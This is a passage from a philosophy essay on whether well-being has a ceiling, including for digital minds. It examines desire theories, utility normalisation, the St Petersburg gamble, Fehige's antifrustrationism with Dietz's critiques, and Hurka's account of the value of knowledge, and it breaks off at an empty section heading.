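A natural response to all these cases is that only some desires matter to well-being. A theory could exclude unreasonable desires, such as an obsession with counting the blades of grass on the lawns of Princeton, or count only desires that people want to have, which would exclude the unwilling addict's cravings. Shulman and Bostrom consider both restrictions and think an engineer could design digital minds that meet them. The first is harder to meet the stricter a theorist is about what counts as reasonable. To meet the second, a mind could also desire to have its desires. It could have dispositions to smile, feel stressed or become subdued as well, if a theory requires those. Since people's desires for love, knowledge and achievement surely count, Shulman and Bostrom propose giving digital minds close analogues of these that are easy to satisfy in virtual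 reality.

This reply works better against some restrictions than others. Virtual reality can satisfy a desire for love only if the love is real, which requires other minds there. A mind that wants to discover something important, not just to feel that it has, needs something important to discover. The more closely a digital mind's desires resemble ours, the harder they are likely to be to satisfy. But Shulman and Bostrom need only a mind that can satisfy its desires more easily than humans can, even if those desires are harder to satisfy than the desire for fourteen stars. Software that doesn't get hungry or ill and has no fixed place in the world could probably do that.

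Requiring people to endorse their desires also excludes too much. Heathwood objects that unreflective people, and animals that can't have desires about their desires, would have no well-being.

Barrett (2025) proposes that something is good for me when I desire it for my own sake. If I hope that a stranger recovers from an illness, I want this for the stranger's sake, so the recovery isn't good for me. The star-lover's desire seems to fail in the same way, because the star-lover wants the stars to exist, but presumably not for its own sake. An engineer would have to choose a different desire, such as a desire to press a red button oneself and for one's own sake, which is odd but not obviously impossible.

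Heathwood himself counts only desires in the sense of *genuine attraction*. He borrows an example from the philosopher Justin Gosling, who badly wants to go for a walk on a fine day but goes instead to comfort a depressed acquaintance. Gosling wanted to make the visit in the sense that he freely chose it, but not in the sense that anything about it appealed to him. Heathwood thinks only the second kind of wanting bears on well-being. Parfit's addict seems to want the drug without being attracted to it, so on this view he gains nothing from getting it.

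The restriction also deals with a case from Fred Feldman. Lois is looking at a dinosaur skeleton in a museum when she overhears someone say how horrible it would be to be eaten by one. She now wants not to be eaten by a dinosaur. If the strength of a desire depends on what she would choose, this is one of her strongest desires all day, and overhearing the remark benefits her tremendously. On Heathwood's view, it benefits her little or not at all, because she can't get worked up about something that isn't going to happen.

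Heathwood's restriction doesn't produce a ceiling. He grants that getting someone hooked on the drug benefits the addict if it really appeals to him each morning and has no bad effects, much like introducing a friend to a hobby they come to love. Some trivially satisfied desires also involve genuine attraction, as Hemmerich points out, so an engineer could fill a mind with them. As a schoolboy, Hemmerich was struck by the beauty of Euler's identity, e^(iπ) + 1 = 0, and wanted it to be true before learning that it had been proved.

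### The desires of AI systems

However, Heathwood's restriction affects which minds have any well-being. He imagines a being that plays chess as IBM's Deep Blue did, always trying to win but with no enthusiasm for winning and no dislike of losing. He concludes that winning does not benefit it. By the same reasoning, a digital mind with a billion satisfied goals and no attraction to any of them would have no well-being.

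Whether present AI systems have desires depends on what desires are. In *AI Wellbeing*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) consider *language agents*, programs that surround a large language model with stored observations, plans and goals written as text. Their main example is a simulated town from 2023 whose inhabitants ran on GPT-3.5. One inhabitant had the goal of holding a Valentine's Day party. It invited the others, asked what activities they would like and planned the party around their answers. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that this is enough for desire on most leading theories, including those on which a desire is a disposition to act so as to bring something about and those on which it is a stored representation that plays the right part in causing behaviour. But if desiring something means being disposed to take pleasure in it, such agents have no desires if they can't feel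 pleasure.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini also suggest that a language agent might satisfy Heathwood's restriction, since it might count as genuinely attracted to an action when it arrives at that action by reasoning from its basic goals and not through some abnormal process like an addiction. This looks too generous. Heathwood's chess player reasons from its goal of winning as well as anything could, and Heathwood describes genuine attraction in terms of enthusiasm and viewing a prospect with pleasure. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini have described how a healthy system of desires works, but a system might work that way while nothing appeals to it.

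The share view gives strange results if these agents do have desires that count. An agent whose only goal is to hold a party would, after a successful party, be as well off as any being could be. The balance view gives the less surprising result that the agent has one satisfied desire, which isn't very much.

### How strong a desire can be

On the balance view, a mind's well-being could rise without limit if it had more and more desires, or stronger and stronger ones. The second route doesn't require implausible numbers of desires about stars, but it does require a way to compare the strength of different minds' desires.

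The usual way to measure the strength of a desire, due to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, uses choices among gambles. Suppose a woman prefers a year of travel to a bicycle, and a bicycle to nothing. She is indifferent between getting the bicycle for certain and a 30% chance of the year of travel. If nothing has a utility of 0 and travel has a utility of 1, the bicycle has a utility of 0.3. Her preference for travel over nothing is then more than three times as strong as her preference for the bicycle over nothing.

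The numbers 0, 300 and 1,000 would describe her choices just as well, since 30% of 1,000 is 300. We therefore can't tell from either set of numbers whether her desire to travel is stronger than someone else's. Likewise, an engineer can't give a digital mind superhumanly strong preferences by multiplying every number in its utility function by a million, because the mind would behave exactly as before.

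To compare agents, a theorist has to put their utilities on a common scale. Zero-one normalisation assigns 0 to each agent's worst possible outcome and 1 to the best, which sets an upper bound by stipulation. A digital mind and a human are both at 1 in their best possible outcomes, so neither can have a stronger preference overall than the other.

A person's level on the zero-one scale is unstable. Someone whose worst outcome has a utility of 0, whose best has 80, and whose actual life has 60 is at 0.75. If they then think of a better outcome, worth 120 on the original scale, they drop to 0.5, although nothing else in their life has changed. If utility has no upper limit, there is no best outcome and zero-one normalisation can't be applied.

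Variance normalisation shifts and stretches each agent's utilities until their average is 0 and their variance, a measure of how spread out they are, is 1. Suppose there are 100 equally likely outcomes. One agent likes half of them and dislikes the other half, so the good ones get a value of 1 and the bad ones −1. A second agent cares about only one outcome, which gets about 9.95, and is indifferent among the rest, which get about −0.1. Moving from a worse outcome to a better one is therefore worth 2 to the first agent and about 10 to the second. With 100 outcomes, no agent can get a value above √99, or about 9.95, but this limit rises with the number of outcomes.

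Shulman and Bostrom describe methods of this kind as giving agents an "equal say" and observe that these methods mostly rule out beings with superhumanly strong preferences. An agent obsessed with one rare outcome, like the second agent, can still have a stronger preference about it than others have about anything, but only by caring less about everything else.

Equal-say methods face three objections. The first is that they ignore psychological complexity, so a digital thermostat might get the same weight as a human being. The second is that they leave out the emotional side of desire, along with other things people use to judge how strongly someone wants something. The third, about cooperation, is that self-interested parties with strong alternatives to an agreement wouldn't accept a method that gives them no more weight than parties without power.

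The third objection is about how to share resources, not how well anyone fares. A powerful person doesn't have stronger desires just because they can walk away from a deal. Shulman and Bostrom consider replacing equal say with weights that reflect bargaining power, and they admit that this comes dangerously close to "might makes right". Such weights also offer no guidance to people who want to help those who can't bargain. The thermostat objection is better, but a theorist could answer it by denying that thermostats have well-being.

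The second objection matters most for upper bounds because it concerns a kind of desire strength that doesn't depend on gambles. On Heathwood's view, a desire is as strong as the attraction the person feels. Nothing in the idea of attraction sets an upper limit, so if amounts of attraction are comparable between minds, a digital mind might be attracted to something far more strongly than any human is. But nobody has shown how to compare these amounts between a human and a piece of software, and the human case gives little evidence about how strong attraction could get. The equal-say methods rule out superhumanly strong preferences because of the scale they choose, not because of evidence about minds.

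### The St Petersburg gamble

There is another argument for a ceiling, which comes from the theory of rational choice. A casino tosses a fair coin until it lands heads. If this happens on the first toss, the player wins a prize worth 2 units of utility. If it happens on the second toss, the prize is worth 4 units, on the third 8, and so on, with the prize doubling each time. The chance that the first heads comes on toss *n* is 1/2^n and the prize is worth 2^n, so each possible toss adds 1 to the expected utility of playing:

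(1/2 × 2) + (1/4 × 4) + (1/8 × 8) + … = 1 + 1 + 1 + …

The game's expected utility is infinite, so someone who maximises expected utility would give up any certain outcome to play. They would also give it up for a one-in-a-trillion chance to play, since a trillionth of infinity is still infinite. But every prize is finite, so whatever the player wins, they would trade it for another chance to play.

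In the original eighteenth-century version, the prizes were money. Daniel Bernoulli's solution, published in 1738, was that each extra coin is worth less to someone who is already rich. If the utility of money grows like its logarithm, the original game is worth only a few coins. But if the utility of money has no upper limit, a casino can always bring the problem back by choosing prizes so large that their utilities double each time. If no outcome has a utility above some number *M*, the utilities can't keep doubling, and no gamble is worth more than *M*.

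The argument has force because infinite expected utility conflicts with one of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms. Suppose that someone prefers the game to a good life, and a good life to a bad one. According to the axiom, a gamble between the game and the bad life must be worse than being certain of the good life if the chance of the game is small enough. But if the game has infinite expected utility, the gamble is better however small that chance is. One can avoid this conflict by restricting von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem to gambles with finitely many outcomes, where unbounded utility causes no contradiction. Also, no casino could actually honour the bets. The argument is therefore a serious reason to accept bounded utility, but not a proof of it.

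Even if utility is bounded, well-being might not be. Let *w* be how well someone's life goes, with no upper limit, and suppose that their utility is 1 − 2^(−*w*), which stays below 1 however large *w* gets. As *w* rises, further improvements matter less and less to this person's choices among gambles, but their life can still get better. The St Petersburg argument supports a ceiling on well-being only with the added premise that a rational, self-interested person maximises expected well-being, so that utility rises in proportion to well-being.

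How plausible the extra premise is depends on the theory of well-being. If strength of preference is whatever choices among gambles reveal, a desire theorist has no separate quantity *w* to appeal to, so the premise is natural. Heathwood takes strength to be felt attraction, and there is no obvious reason why a person should weigh chances of satisfying a desire in exact proportion to its strength in that sense. The St Petersburg argument is therefore strongest against the version of the desire theory that makes comparisons between minds hardest. Even if each agent's utility has its own limit *M*, it doesn't follow that a digital mind's limit is higher than, lower than or equal to a human's. Comparing them would require a further assumption, such as zero-one normalisation, which would face the objections to equal-say methods.

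Bounded utility also has problems. Suppose that a life barely worth living has *w* = 0, a flourishing human life has *w* = 1, and utility is 1 − 2^(−*w*). A life at *w* = 10 then has a utility of about 0.9990. Someone offered that life for certain would turn down a gamble with a 99.8% chance of a life at *w* = 1,000,000 and a 0.2% chance of a life at *w* = 0, because the gamble's expected utility is only 0.998. No better prize would change their mind. For any bounded utility function, once a person is close enough to the limit, there is some small risk that no prize could justify.

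An unbounded *w* has the opposite fault. Someone who maximises its expected value would swap a flourishing human life for a one-in-a-billion chance of a life at *w* = 2,000,000,000, even though they would almost certainly end up with a life barely worth living. Many people find this at least as bad as the excessive caution.

A similar problem arises for terrible lives if utility is bounded below, as a St Petersburg game with ever worse outcomes would suggest it is. Suppose that a life at *w* = −10 has a utility of −0.9990, the mirror image of the life at 10. A person certain to have that life would prefer a gamble with a 99.8% chance of a life at *w* = −1,000,000 and a 0.2% chance of a life at 0. They would risk suffering of almost any severity for a tiny chance of a life at 0.

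A defender of the ceiling can answer that these choices only look absurd. If well-being is bounded and utility tracks it, the life labelled 1,000,000 is hardly better than the one labelled 10, so it is reasonable not to risk much for it. But the defender then has to explain why a life with vastly more satisfied desires, each as strong as before, is hardly better for the person living it. On the balance view it is vastly better, and on the share view it may be no better at all.

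## Antifrustrationism and well-being as the absence of frustrated preferences

The share view and the balance view disagree about what a new satisfied desire is worth, but on both it can make someone better off. In *A Pareto Principle for Possible People*, Christoph Fehige (1998) argued that it never does. He called his position *antifrustrationism*: other things being equal, having a satisfied preference and having no preference at all are equally good. On this view, a frustrated preference is bad, but satisfying it can at most remove the badness, so we do no good by creating extra preferences and satisfying them.

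Fehige asked how good a world is, assuming that this depends only on the preferences it contains and whether they are satisfied or frustrated. His doctrine extends to well-being if how well someone fares also depends only on their preferences (used here to mean the same as desires). Fehige and Wessels (1998) accept this condition in *Preferences*, the collection that includes his paper, and hold that morality is in essence about welfare, and welfare about preferences.

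### Kate and the red tree

Suppose we paint the tree nearest to the Sydney Opera House red, and then give Kate a pill that makes her wish that this tree were red. Fehige asks whether we have done her a favour. She has one more satisfied preference, but it is hard to say what she has gained. Parfit makes a similar point with his example of an addict, though Kate's case is cleaner because she has no cravings or dependence.

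If Kate's wish has a strength of 5, the balance view and antifrustrationism score her three possible situations like this:

| | No wish about the tree | Wishes it were red, and it is | Wishes it were red, but it is green |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balance view | 0 | 5 | −5 |
| Antifrustrationism | 0 | 0 | −5 |

On both views, Kate is badly off if she wants the tree to be red and it is green, and painting it red would help her. They differ only on whether Kate is better off with the pill and a red tree than without the pill.

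The example is good evidence that some new satisfied desires are worthless, but weaker evidence that all of them are, because we drugged Kate and the tree may be thousands of miles away from her. Suppose instead that she lives in Sydney, comes to love red trees without anyone's interference, and is delighted by this one on her way to work every morning. She then seems to have gained something. An antifrustrationist can answer that Kate already wanted her mornings to be pleasant, and that the tree satisfies this older desire. But if she was already perfectly content with her mornings, the antifrustrationist has to hold that her delight adds nothing to her life, because she wasn't missing it. The case for antifrustrationism depends more on whether that is believable than on whether the pill did Kate a favour.

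### Zero as the ceiling

With *D* for the strength of a desire and *S* for how far it is satisfied, antifrustrationism gives

well-being = −Σ *D* × (1 − *S*)

Antifrustrationism counts frustrated desires against well-being, as the balance view does, but gives no credit for satisfied ones. Of the three people compared earlier, A had one frustrated desire out of ten and scores −1, B had a hundred out of a thousand and scores −100, and C had none and scores 0. B therefore has the worst life of the three, despite having the best on the balance view.

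Under antifrustrationism, the maximum level of well-being is zero, because nobody can have less than no frustration. C has reached it. As on the share view, A could reach it by ceasing to want the tenth thing, and Anna, who wants only to lie in bed, is already there. If she lost that desire too, she would stay at zero. A mind that watches colours drift past and wants nothing is therefore as well off as any being could be.

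Suppose a human life that goes well by ordinary standards scores −40, perhaps because of a failed business, a quarrel that never healed and some smaller disappointments. No possible mind can be better off than this person by more than 40. A digital mind with a billion satisfied desires and no frustrated ones is better off by exactly 40, and so is the mind that watches the colours. The gap would be 2 if the human life had scored −2, and 4,000 if it had scored −4,000. Under antifrustrationism, how much better a life can be than an ordinary human life therefore depends on how much frustration ordinary lives contain.

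To interpret the number 40, we convert it into headroom by dividing it by the distance between a life barely worth living and a flourishing one. But if a life barely worth living is one exactly as good as an empty life, it scores 0, the same as the ceiling. The formula then gives (0 + 40) / (−40 − 0) = −1, and it would give −1 for any other human score too. The measure breaks down because, under antifrustrationism, flourishing humans are worse off than someone whose life is empty.

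An antifrustrationist could use a different reference point, such as a life so hard that the person living it is only just glad to be alive. If that life scores −1,000, the flourishing human is 960 above it and headroom is 40/960, or about 0.04. If it scores −80, the flourishing human is only 40 above it and headroom is 40/40, or 1.

The human score also depends on how the theory treats time spent waiting for a preference to be satisfied. Dietz (2023), in *Making desires satisfied, making satisfied desires*, explains antifrustrationism using Peter Singer's comparison of preferences to entries in a moral ledger. Creating an unsatisfied preference enters a debit, and satisfying the preference cancels it. Suppose a woman wants a child from the age of 25, with a strength of 10, and has one at 35. If only the final state of the ledger counts, the ten years of waiting don't lower her well-being.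 If each year of wanting counts, they lower it by 100. On the final-state reading, a lucky person who dies content could be very near the ceiling. On the yearly reading, even a short wait, such as being hungry before dinner, puts a person below the ceiling, and most people are probably far below it.

For an antifrustrationist, extra subjective time is at best harmless, so a superhuman mind that experiences more of it can end up worse off than a human. A human who accumulates half a point of frustration a year scores −40 after eighty years. A digital mind with the same psychology that runs a thousand times faster would live through 80,000 subjective years in that time and score −40,000. On the balance view, by contrast, extra subjective time is good for anyone whose satisfactions outweigh their frustrations.

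But the ceiling doesn't limit how much a mind can gain. If an engineer gives a mind a desire of strength 1,000,000 and leaves it unsatisfied, the mind is at −1,000,000. Satisfying that desire would then benefit it 25,000 times as much as removing every frustration from the human life at −40. Such a mind could count as one of Shulman and Bostrom's super-beneficiaries, because that depends on how efficiently a being gains well-being, not on the level it reaches. Antifrustrationists have a strong reason never to build one, but if someone else did, its claim on resources could be as overwhelming as that of Nozick's monster.

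### Making desires satisfied

The idea behind Kate's case predates Fehige's paper. John Rawls had objected that people who value the satisfaction of desire must be ready to abandon their loyalties and convictions whenever new ones promise more satisfaction overall. In 1989 the political philosopher Brian Barry replied that this misunderstands the view, which is that it's good to satisfy the wants a person actually has. Barry adapted the slogan that we should favour making people happy but be neutral about making happy people, which is about population. His version was in favour of "making desires satisfied, but neutral about making satisfied desires".

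Dietz calls theories that follow Barry's slogan *reactive*, and calls a theory *proactive* if it implies that acquiring new satisfied desires directly benefits a person, as the balance view does.

Apart from cases like Kate's, Dietz gives several reasons to favour reactive theories. Desires are supposed to be states that the world must fit, so changing our desires to match the world looks like cheating. Connie Rosati holds that what is good for someone must suit them, and that a person made to care about something by hypnosis or a mad neurosurgeon has instead been altered to suit it. Many people also want a theory of well-being to be subjective, but on a proactive theory satisfied desires are an objective good, and having more of them benefits people whether or not they care about having more. Finally, reactive theories fit David Hume's idea that reason serves the desires we happen to have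 and does not choose them.

On the other side, it seems good for someone to discover a hobby or dish they come to love, and the life of a person who cares about hardly anything seems to lack something. Dietz also thinks that proactive theories treat new frustrated desires more consistently and better explain why death is bad.

Two principles that Dietz finds difficult to deny make reactive theories hard to state precisely. Suppose a hypnotist makes a woman want a copy of *The Song of Roland*. Even if the hypnosis did her no good, getting the book would then benefit her. Dietz calls this principle *Post-Acquisition Benefit*. Now suppose a bystander can't stop the hypnotist but knows what is coming, and orders the book in advance so that it arrives when the woman wants it. This also benefits her, a principle Dietz calls *Bystander Benefit*.

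Barry's slogan and Post-Acquisition Benefit together imply Fehige's doctrine. Barry's slogan implies that the woman is as well off with the desire and the book as she would be without the desire. Post-Acquisition Benefit implies that she is better off with the desire and the book than with the desire and no book. So she is better off without the desire than with the desire and no book. A satisfied desire is then as good as no desire, and a frustrated desire is worse than either. This is a better argument for antifrustrationism than Kate's case alone, because it shows that anyone who rejects the doctrine must also reject Barry's slogan or Post-Acquisition Benefit.

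One response is to reject Post-Acquisition Benefit for desires with the wrong kind of cause, such as hypnosis or an infomercial. Dietz objects that getting the book still seems to benefit the woman. The restriction also does not limit well-being, since a person could keep gaining by forming and satisfying new desires that have acceptable causes.

The other response is to deny that there is a single fact about how well off the woman is in each situation. According to *actualism*, how good any possible life is for someone depends on the desires they actually have. If the hypnotist both creates the desire and buys the book, the book benefits her but the hypnosis doesn't, because on this view the book would have been just as good for her without the hypnosis. But actualism then implies that she would have benefited from a book she didn't want. As Eden Lin points out, it can also imply that someone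 would have been well off in a life where every desire they had was frustrated. Another option is to ignore desires the person doesn't yet have. Saving money for next year would then not benefit someone who doesn't care now about next year, and Bystander Benefit would be false.

Dietz constructs a more careful theory, on which a desire counts from an evaluator's perspective only if its existence doesn't depend on what that evaluator does at the time. The hypnotist can't count the woman's future desire as a benefit, but the bystander can. This theory has strange implications for a digital mind with a billion satisfied desires. On the day the engineer decides whether to create the desires, they don't benefit the mind from the engineer's perspective, but they benefit it enormously from everyone else's, and from the engineer's own perspective a day later. Dietz thinks this dependence on perspective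 is unacceptable. The theory also sets no upper bound on well-being, since nothing limits how well off the mind is from the other perspectives.

Dale Dorsey keeps the proactive account of how well off people are but changes the account of what they have reason to do. In a case he adapts from Richard Arneson, an athlete can pursue his Olympic dreams with mixed success or take a pill that makes him want only to be competent at shuffleboard, which he would easily manage. Dorsey grants that the pill would give him a higher level of well-being but says the athlete has no self-interested reason to take it. Dietz finds this unstable, because anyone who thinks taking the pill would be a tragedy surely thinks it would make the athlete worse off.

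Antifrustrationism handles the athlete no better. If his mixed success leaves him at −30, the pill takes him to 0, so he should be glad of it. On this view, getting rid of a frustrated desire is exactly as good as satisfying it. If Kate's tree is green, an antidote to the pill would be as good for her as a pot of paint. This clashes with one of the main reasons for wanting a reactive theory, that we shouldn't adjust our desires to fit the world. Dietz similarly objects that antifrustrationism makes frustration an objective evil, much as a hedonist might hold that pain is bad but pleasure isn't good. Neither point refutes Fehige, but someone drawn to his view by Barry's slogan may find that it doesn't deliver what they wanted.

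Defenders of the balance view can explain differently why the pills seem wrong. Dietz suggests that people have reasons to be true to themselves and to respect each other's autonomy, and that these reasons aren't about well-being. On this view, we wronged Kate by drugging her, even if we also benefited her slightly. This explains the athlete's case quite well but is less convincing for Kate, because she doesn't seem to benefit even if she asked for the pill.

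### New frustrations and early deaths

Nearly everyone agrees that giving someone a desire that will go unsatisfied harms them. Dietz thinks this gives a reactive theorist some reason to say that giving someone a desire that will be satisfied benefits them. An antifrustrationist can reply that the cases differ, because Kate has a complaint if her wish is frustrated but lacks nothing if we never give her a wish that we could have satisfied. Many people similarly think that we ought not to create people who will be miserable but have no duty to create people who will be happy. This analogy helps only those who already accept the asymmetry about creating people, which philosophers have found hard to justify.

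Death is a harder problem. It is usually bad for the person who dies because it deprives them of the good things that more life would have brought. On a reactive theory, it is bad only if further life would have satisfied desires the person already had. This gives a reasonable answer for most adults. Suppose a woman of thirty wants to raise her children and finish her book. If dying now would leave her with a score of −500 and living to old age would leave her at −40, her death is very bad for her.

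Dietz's counterexamples are people who want little or nothing from the years ahead: a newborn baby, a teenager who lives for the day, and a lover in despair. The teenager and the lover are probably weaker counterexamples than they look. People have many desires that they aren't thinking about, and a teenager who learned that she had a month to live would soon find out how much she wanted to go on living. The baby does lack such desires. If it would have grown up to have a flourishing life at −40, a painless death spares it nearly all of that frustration, and antifrustrationism implies that it is better off dying. The death may still be terrible for its parents, and killing it may still be wrong for other reasons. But hardly anyone will believe that a healthy baby is better off dying in its sleep.

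### Empty worlds and crowded ones

By the same reasoning, antifrustrationism implies that a perfectly satisfied life is no better than never existing, and that a life with one unsatisfied desire is worse. Fehige accepts this, though Dietz expects many people to hesitate to follow him. The view also implies that a world of ten billion flourishing people, each at −40, is worse than a world with nobody in it.

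An antifrustrationist can reply that this is no reason to destroy the world, because the people who already live in it want to go on living. The reply works only if future people don't outnumber them too heavily. Suppose that killing all eight billion people alive today would cause each of them 1,000 units of frustration, or 8 trillion in total. If a trillion people would otherwise live after them with a well-being of −40 each, killing everyone now would prevent 40 trillion units. An antifrustrationist who adds up scores would have to count that as an improvement. To avoid this, they need a principle that forbids killing whatever the total, or a rule other than addition for combining scores across lives.

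*Antifrustrationism*, a call for research from the Center on Long-Term Risk, which works to prevent suffering on a huge scale, lists eight critiques of the doctrine. It calls those by Gustaf Arrhenius, Jesper Ryberg, Sven Danielsson and Nils Holtug the most interesting, and suggests that someone write a defence. The critics come mostly from population ethics, the study of how to compare worlds with different numbers of people, and many of them face the choice in the title of Danielsson's paper, *Between the Repugnant and the Gloomy?* (1996).

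Parfit's Repugnant Conclusion, as described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Repugnant Conclusion*, is that for any population with a very high quality of life, some much larger population would be better even though its members' lives are barely worth living. Ranking populations by total well-being leads to this conclusion if lives can have positive well-being. For example, 10 billion people at 100 have a total of 1 trillion, while 2 trillion people at 1 have a total of 2 trillion. Antifrustrationism avoids the conclusion because on this view no life ever adds anything positive, which also makes the view gloomy.

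Antifrustrationism does not escape every problem of this kind either. A thousand flourishing people at −40 have a total of −40,000, while one person whose whole life is agony might be at −30,000. If we add up the scores, a world containing only the person in agony is better than a world containing only the thousand flourishing people, which seems at least as repugnant as Parfit's conclusion. An antifrustrationist could instead rank worlds by their worst-off member, which would put the flourishing world far ahead. That would change how we combine different people's lives, but not the ceiling on each life.

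### Whether anyone can gain by existing

Comparing a life with never existing is controversial. Holtug's *On the value of coming into existence* (2001) argues that existence can be better or worse for a person than never existing, so creating people can benefit or harm them. An antifrustrationist can agree about the harm but must reject the benefit. The Center for Reducing Suffering takes a similar position in its reply to Theron Pummer, who argues from the badness of death that the absence of a possible person can be worse than their existence. The Center thinks a world in which someone exists only to be tortured is obviously worse than a world without that person, but points out that one can accept this comparison without accepting Pummer's.

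Bykvist argues in *The Benefits of Coming into Existence* that nothing has value, not even neutral value, for a person who doesn't exist, so nobody is better or worse off for having come into existence. If Bykvist is right, an antifrustrationist can't say that a life with one disappointment is worse *for its owner* than never existing. This makes antifrustrationism less bleak, but it doesn't remove the upper bound on well-being. Kate exists whether or not she takes the pill, and the mind that watches the colours exists too, so the claim that neither could be better off doesn't depend on a comparison with non-existence.

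Many attempts to reconcile God with suffering assume that God benefited us by creating us. In *Is God Our Benefactor?*, Karlsen argues that causing someone to exist can't benefit that person, and that if antifrustrationism is the correct theory of welfare, the idea of a benevolent Creator is incoherent. It does follow that creating people was not itself a kindness, but the claim of incoherence seems too strong, since a Creator might make people for some other reason and then be kind to them.

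David Benatar reaches a similar conclusion about being born, but for a different reason. In *Better Never to Have Been* (2006) he argues that the presence of pain is bad and the presence of pleasure is good, that the absence of pain is good even if nobody enjoys it, and that the absence of pleasure is not bad unless somebody is deprived of it. Someone who never exists avoids the pains and is not deprived of the pleasures, so coming into existence is always a harm. Benatar's argument sets no upper bound on well-being, though it is often grouped with Fehige's. He allows that pleasures are good for people who exist, so one life can contain vastly more good than another. A digital mind could fare a million times better than any human and still have been harmed by its creation if it once felt a pinprick.

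Fehige's ceiling is stricter, but it holds only if preferences are all that matter to well-being. Someone might agree with him about preferences and still think that knowledge or friendship is good for people whether or not they want it. On such a mixed theory, Kate gains nothing from the pill, but she may gain a great deal from learning how trees grow. Preferences could then contribute no more than the absence of frustration, but a life could get better than that for as long as knowledge and friendship kept adding to it.

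## Whether the value of knowledge and achievement levels off

Listing knowledge and achievement as goods doesn't settle whether they can keep making a life better without limit. A theory also needs a measure of how much good a particular truth or success does. Thomas Hurka, a philosopher at the University of Toronto, proposed one for both goods in his book *Perfectionism* (1993) and updated it in the 2023 Uehiro Lectures, which he gave in Oxford in March 2024.

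On Hurka's account, the value of someone's knowledge depends on how many truths they know and how significant each one is. A fundamental law of physics is well worth knowing for its own sake, while the number of blades of grass on a lawn is worth almost nothing. Achievements vary in the same way, from finding a cure for cancer to tying a shoelace. The value of knowledge could therefore level off because there is a limit to how significant a single truth can be, or because each additional truth adds less value. Hurka accepts a version of both ideas, though he is trying to explain what makes some knowledge better than other knowledge, not to find a limit on well-being.

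### How much a single truth can be worth

Hurka calls a truth *intrinsically general* to the extent that it covers more objects, times and places. The laws of motion, which apply to everything everywhere, are more general than a law about falling bodies on Earth, and far more general than a fact about one lawn. He values generality because thinking about distant places and times exercises rational powers that other animals lack, and because, if knowledge is a match between mind and world, knowing a more general truth matches the mind to more of the world.

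He then argues that this value can't rise in proportion to how much a truth covers. If a fact about one atom were worth 1 unit, a law about all of the roughly 10^80 atoms in the observable universe would be worth 10^80 units. Someone who knew that law would have almost no reason to care whether they knew anything else. Hurka concludes that the value of extra generality "must therefore diminish and have an upper bound".

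The example of the law about atoms doesn't quite establish an upper bound. If a truth gained one unit of value each time its coverage grew tenfold, that law would be worth 81 units, which isn't absurd, and the scale would have no upper limit. A bound becomes necessary when a truth covers infinitely many things, as a theorem about every whole number does. On the tenfold scale, that theorem would be infinitely valuable, and one lesson in arithmetic would outweigh any finite amount of other knowledge. That conclusion is absurd, so the bound looks right.

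This bound limits how much value a single truth can gain from its scope. As with desires, it does not limit the total value of many truths.

### Seven truths and how they connect

Hurka suspects that another feature, *relative generality*, matters more. A truth has it to the extent that the person has used it to explain other truths they know. He describes biologists studying how water temperature affected each species in a pond north of Toronto. Their knowledge covered little of the world, but they could use it to explain many facts about the pond. A historian's knowledge of a single battle can be similar if the battle explains much of what came later.

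To illustrate the measure, Hurka gives every truth one unit of value for itself and one more for each other truth that the person has used it to explain. Take someone who knows seven truths:

- If none of them explains any other, the total is 7.
- If one explains the other six, it is worth 7 and the others 1 each, for a total of 13.
- If one explains two, and each of those explains two more, the top truth is worth 7, the middle two are worth 3 each and the bottom four are worth 1 each, for a total of 17.

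The same rule applies to larger trees. Suppose a tree has *d* levels and each truth above the bottom directly explains two others. A truth with *m* levels from its own down to the bottom is worth 2^*m* − 1, because that is how many truths there are in its part of the tree, counting itself. There are 2^(*d*−*m*) such truths, so together they are worth 2^*d* − 2^(*d*−*m*). Adding up all the levels gives

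total = (*d* − 1) × 2^*d* + 1

With three levels the total is 17, as before, or about 2.4 units per truth. With ten levels there are 1,023 truths and the total is 9,217, or about 9 units per truth. So on this count the value of knowledge doesn't level off, since a new truth that fits into a system is worth more the larger the system already is.

How fast the total rises depends on the shape of the system. Seven truths in a single chain, each explaining the next, would score 7 + 6 + 5 + 4 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 28, well above the tree's score. Hurka attaches no significance to these particular numbers and calls this the most simple-minded way of assigning them, so the growth rate is weak evidence about digital minds. Connected knowledge would still be worth more than the same truths in isolation if the numbers were different.

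Being wrong about the deepest matters can leave most of the total value intact. Hurka supposes that a well-supported but false belief has half the value of knowledge. If the top belief in the three-level tree is false in this way, it is worth 3.5 units and the total is 13.5, because the six truths beneath it keep their full value. A mind with the correct fundamental theory would be only 3.5 units ahead of a human with a good but mistaken theory of the same facts. To get far ahead, it would have to know many more things.

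### Further truths of the same kind

Counting truths is a problem because someone who knows one truth seems also to know endless trivial variants of it, which would make everyone's total infinite. Hurka answers that we can imagine dividing truths into "a large but finite set of kinds", with trivial variants in the same kind. Further truths of a kind then have either no value or value that falls rapidly towards zero, so the number of kinds of truth a person knows matters most.

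Suppose each further truth of a kind is worth half as much as the one before. However many a person learns, the kind contributes at most

1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … = 2

The discount has to apply to explanation too, or a mind could get round it by explaining a million similar facts. Treat each level of the tree as one kind. The four bottom truths in the three-level tree are then worth 1.875 together. Each middle truth is worth 1 for itself and 1.5 for the two it explains, and since the middle truths are of one kind, they count for 2.5 and 1.25. The top truth is worth 1 + 1.5 + 1.875 = 4.375. The total is exactly 10, down from 17. In larger trees the drop is much steeper:

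| Levels | Truths | Simple count | Count with halving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 17 | 10 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 9,217 | 160 |
| 20 | 1,048,575 | 19,922,945 | 715 |

Going from ten levels to twenty multiplies the number of truths by about a thousand but the discounted score by less than five. Almost all of the gain comes from the ten new kinds of truth.

If the number of kinds is finite, the value of knowledge has a ceiling. With 1,000 kinds, the truths that any one truth explains can add at most 2 units per kind to its value, or 2,000 in all. No truth is then worth more than 2,001 units, no kind contributes more than twice that, and nobody's knowledge can score above 4,002,000. Nobody can reach this limit, since one more truth always adds something, and people may be far below it. Someone who had mastered 100 of the 1,000 kinds and knew nothing of the rest would score at most 40,200, about a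 hundredth of the maximum.

Hurka's word "rapidly" matters because diminishing value doesn't by itself imply a ceiling. If the first truth of a kind were worth 1 unit, the second 1/2, the third 1/3 and so on, each would add less than the last, yet the total would have no limit. But the total would pass 10 units only after about 12,000 truths and 20 after about 272 million, so the lack of a ceiling would make little practical difference.

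### Whether truths worth knowing could run out

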